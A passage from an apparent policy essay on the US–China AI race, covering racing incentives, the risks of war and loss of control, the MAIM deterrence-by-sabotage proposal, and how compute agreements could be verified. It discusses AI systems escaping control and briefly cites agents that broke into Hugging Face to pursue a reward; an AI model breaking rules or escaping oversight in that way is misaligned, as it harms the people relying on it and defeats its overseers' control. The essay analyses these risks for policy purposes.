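However, both countries will hold back only if both governments believe in the danger. If American officials estimate the danger at 1% per racer and Chinese officials estimate it at 3%, the United States will race and China will hold back. China will expect an outcome worth −2, and will accept it only because it would expect −3 if it also raced.

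Fear of coming second, however, pushes countries to race despite the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, warns that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If losing the race were worth −50 in the table instead of 1, a country whose rival was racing would join in until the danger reached 53% per racer.

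### The three dangers of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that if the United States starts an AI race, it could lose the race or provoke a war, or people could lose control of the winning AI.

One argument is that an AI race could lead to war even if AI gave no one a decisive weapon. The race would push armed forces to automate more decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments can count aircraft and missiles but can't easily measure AI abilities, so both sides might expect to win the same war. A secret cyberattack could also have crippled one side's forces without its leaders knowing. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the two countries might fight anyway.

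Racing would also make loss of control more likely, because companies would have less time for safety research and governments would keep more of their work secret. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. The survey is old, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face are a more recent, small example of systems breaking rules to pursue a reward.

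Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, whereas one that was barely ahead could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking, and on the American government using its lead for safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. Aschenbrenner is right that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety, but a country can keep a lead it already has without declaring a race to superintelligence.

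Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would accept the monitoring needed for a ban on superintelligence, and put more hope in countries sharing safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of an AI system. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research would also help with the difference in beliefs described in the example above, because each government could examine the other's evidence of danger.

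Sharing safety methods can speed up a rival's AI development. For example, training a model on human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped develop as safety research, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Tests for dangerous behaviour and methods for isolating agents would be safer to share first, because they add little to what a model can do.

### How human-level AI might change national power

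The race to AGI matters less if the winner gains little from it. CNAS identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power. The examples and limits in the table are illustrative.

| Mechanism | Example | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | AI does the work of millions of engineers | Factories and power lines still take years to build |
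| Influence over the global information environment | People in most countries get their news from one country's assistants | Governments can block them or support others |
| New military capabilities | AI finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks | Enough nuclear weapons survive to deter an attack |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | A system damages the country that built it | Operators notice in time to contain it |
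| Downstream political effects | Job losses turn voters against the government | Benefits and retraining ease the shock |

As CNAS argues, technical success doesn't automatically bring dominance. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, for example, did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. Success can also hurt the state that gets there first. A system that escaped control would probably do its earliest damage at home, and sudden unemployment could make a government too weak to use its new advantage abroad.

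CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The second phase is probably the most dangerous, because a rival that fears permanent defeat has its last chance to act. But if AGI arrives gradually or in secret, both governments may be unable to tell which phase they are in.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage will keep any state from trying to gain dominance by building superintelligence, because the state would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

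Rivals could start with spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could attack the power or cooling of the data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself.

This kind of deterrence depends on rivals being able to see what a project is doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, and spies have often got into technology companies. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, and an important advance might come from a better method that needs no new building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect projects and report whether they kept to agreed limits, without revealing the projects' secrets. Until then, better protection against theft would weaken this kind of deterrence, because measures that keep spies away from a model's weights also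 stop a rival from learning that a project is harmless.

Sabotaging one AI training run is much easier than ending a whole programme. Suppose a run depends on five data centres and an attack on each has an independent 70% chance of success. The chance of disabling at least one, and so interrupting the run, is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The chance of disabling all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The company could restart from a saved copy at the surviving sites, so the attacker would have to strike again, probably against better defences. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can answer that repeated delays may be enough to make a bid for dominance pointless. But China would have to disable more sites than the United States to cause the same delay, because the United States has far more computing power.

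**Both sides can keep the conflict limited.** MAIM requires a state to attack first, against a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree in advance on which responses to expect, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

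These measures would help, but the two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so AI research may be automated gradually. A government would risk attacking an ordinary company if it acted too early, or being too late if it waited. Intelligence agencies could also raise false alarms. If they have a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false report in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

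MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning that rivals may attack AI projects than as a way to keep the peace. It can keep the peace only if all three premises hold, and a government can launch an attack even if they don't. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might try to stop China from developing AGI. This would be a good way to find out how poorly officials could judge when to act. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft would be less likely than bombing to start a war, and a country that expected to catch up this way would have less reason to sabotage its rival.

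### What each side could check

An agreement between the two countries could begin with data centres and chips, because data centres are large and chips come from few factories. Satellites can find a large site but can't measure it well. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger was about four times the low end. Inspectors inside could count the chips and compare the count with the electricity bill.

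The two governments could also keep a register of new AI chips and check the location of some of them by timing their replies to a signal. Older chips would be a problem because, if SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling, more than a million H100-equivalents have already reached China without being accurately recorded. The register would cover more of the world's computing power each year as companies replaced their old chips.

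Inspectors would find it harder to know what the chips are doing. Records of power use and network traffic may help them tell whether chips are training a model or running one for users, but companies would worry about exposing their methods, and an operator could try to disguise one activity as the other. Inspectors have no reliable way to find a new training method in a researcher's notebook, or to discover abilities that a model's owner hides.

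The military promise that Bessent described would be especially hard to verify. A drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for an officer's approval, and a programmer could remove that requirement in minutes. The promise may still influence how each country trains its forces, but neither could safely rely on the other to keep it in a war.

Checks on computing power will also become less effective over time. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about as much electricity as a large factory. Running at 40% of its top speed, it would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER bill. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then three years later the same site could train an equally capable model in about eleven days. Rendall and colleagues expect better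 algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Inspections would therefore be most useful if human-level AI arrived early, while it still required enormous data centres, but treaties with inspections usually take years to negotiate.

Governments can agree faster if they start with what they can already verify. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had argued for years about inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out. The United States and China could begin by declaring every data centre above a certain size and letting each other check the list by satellite. Washington might offer looser chip controls in return for on-site inspections, though AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered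 few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy.
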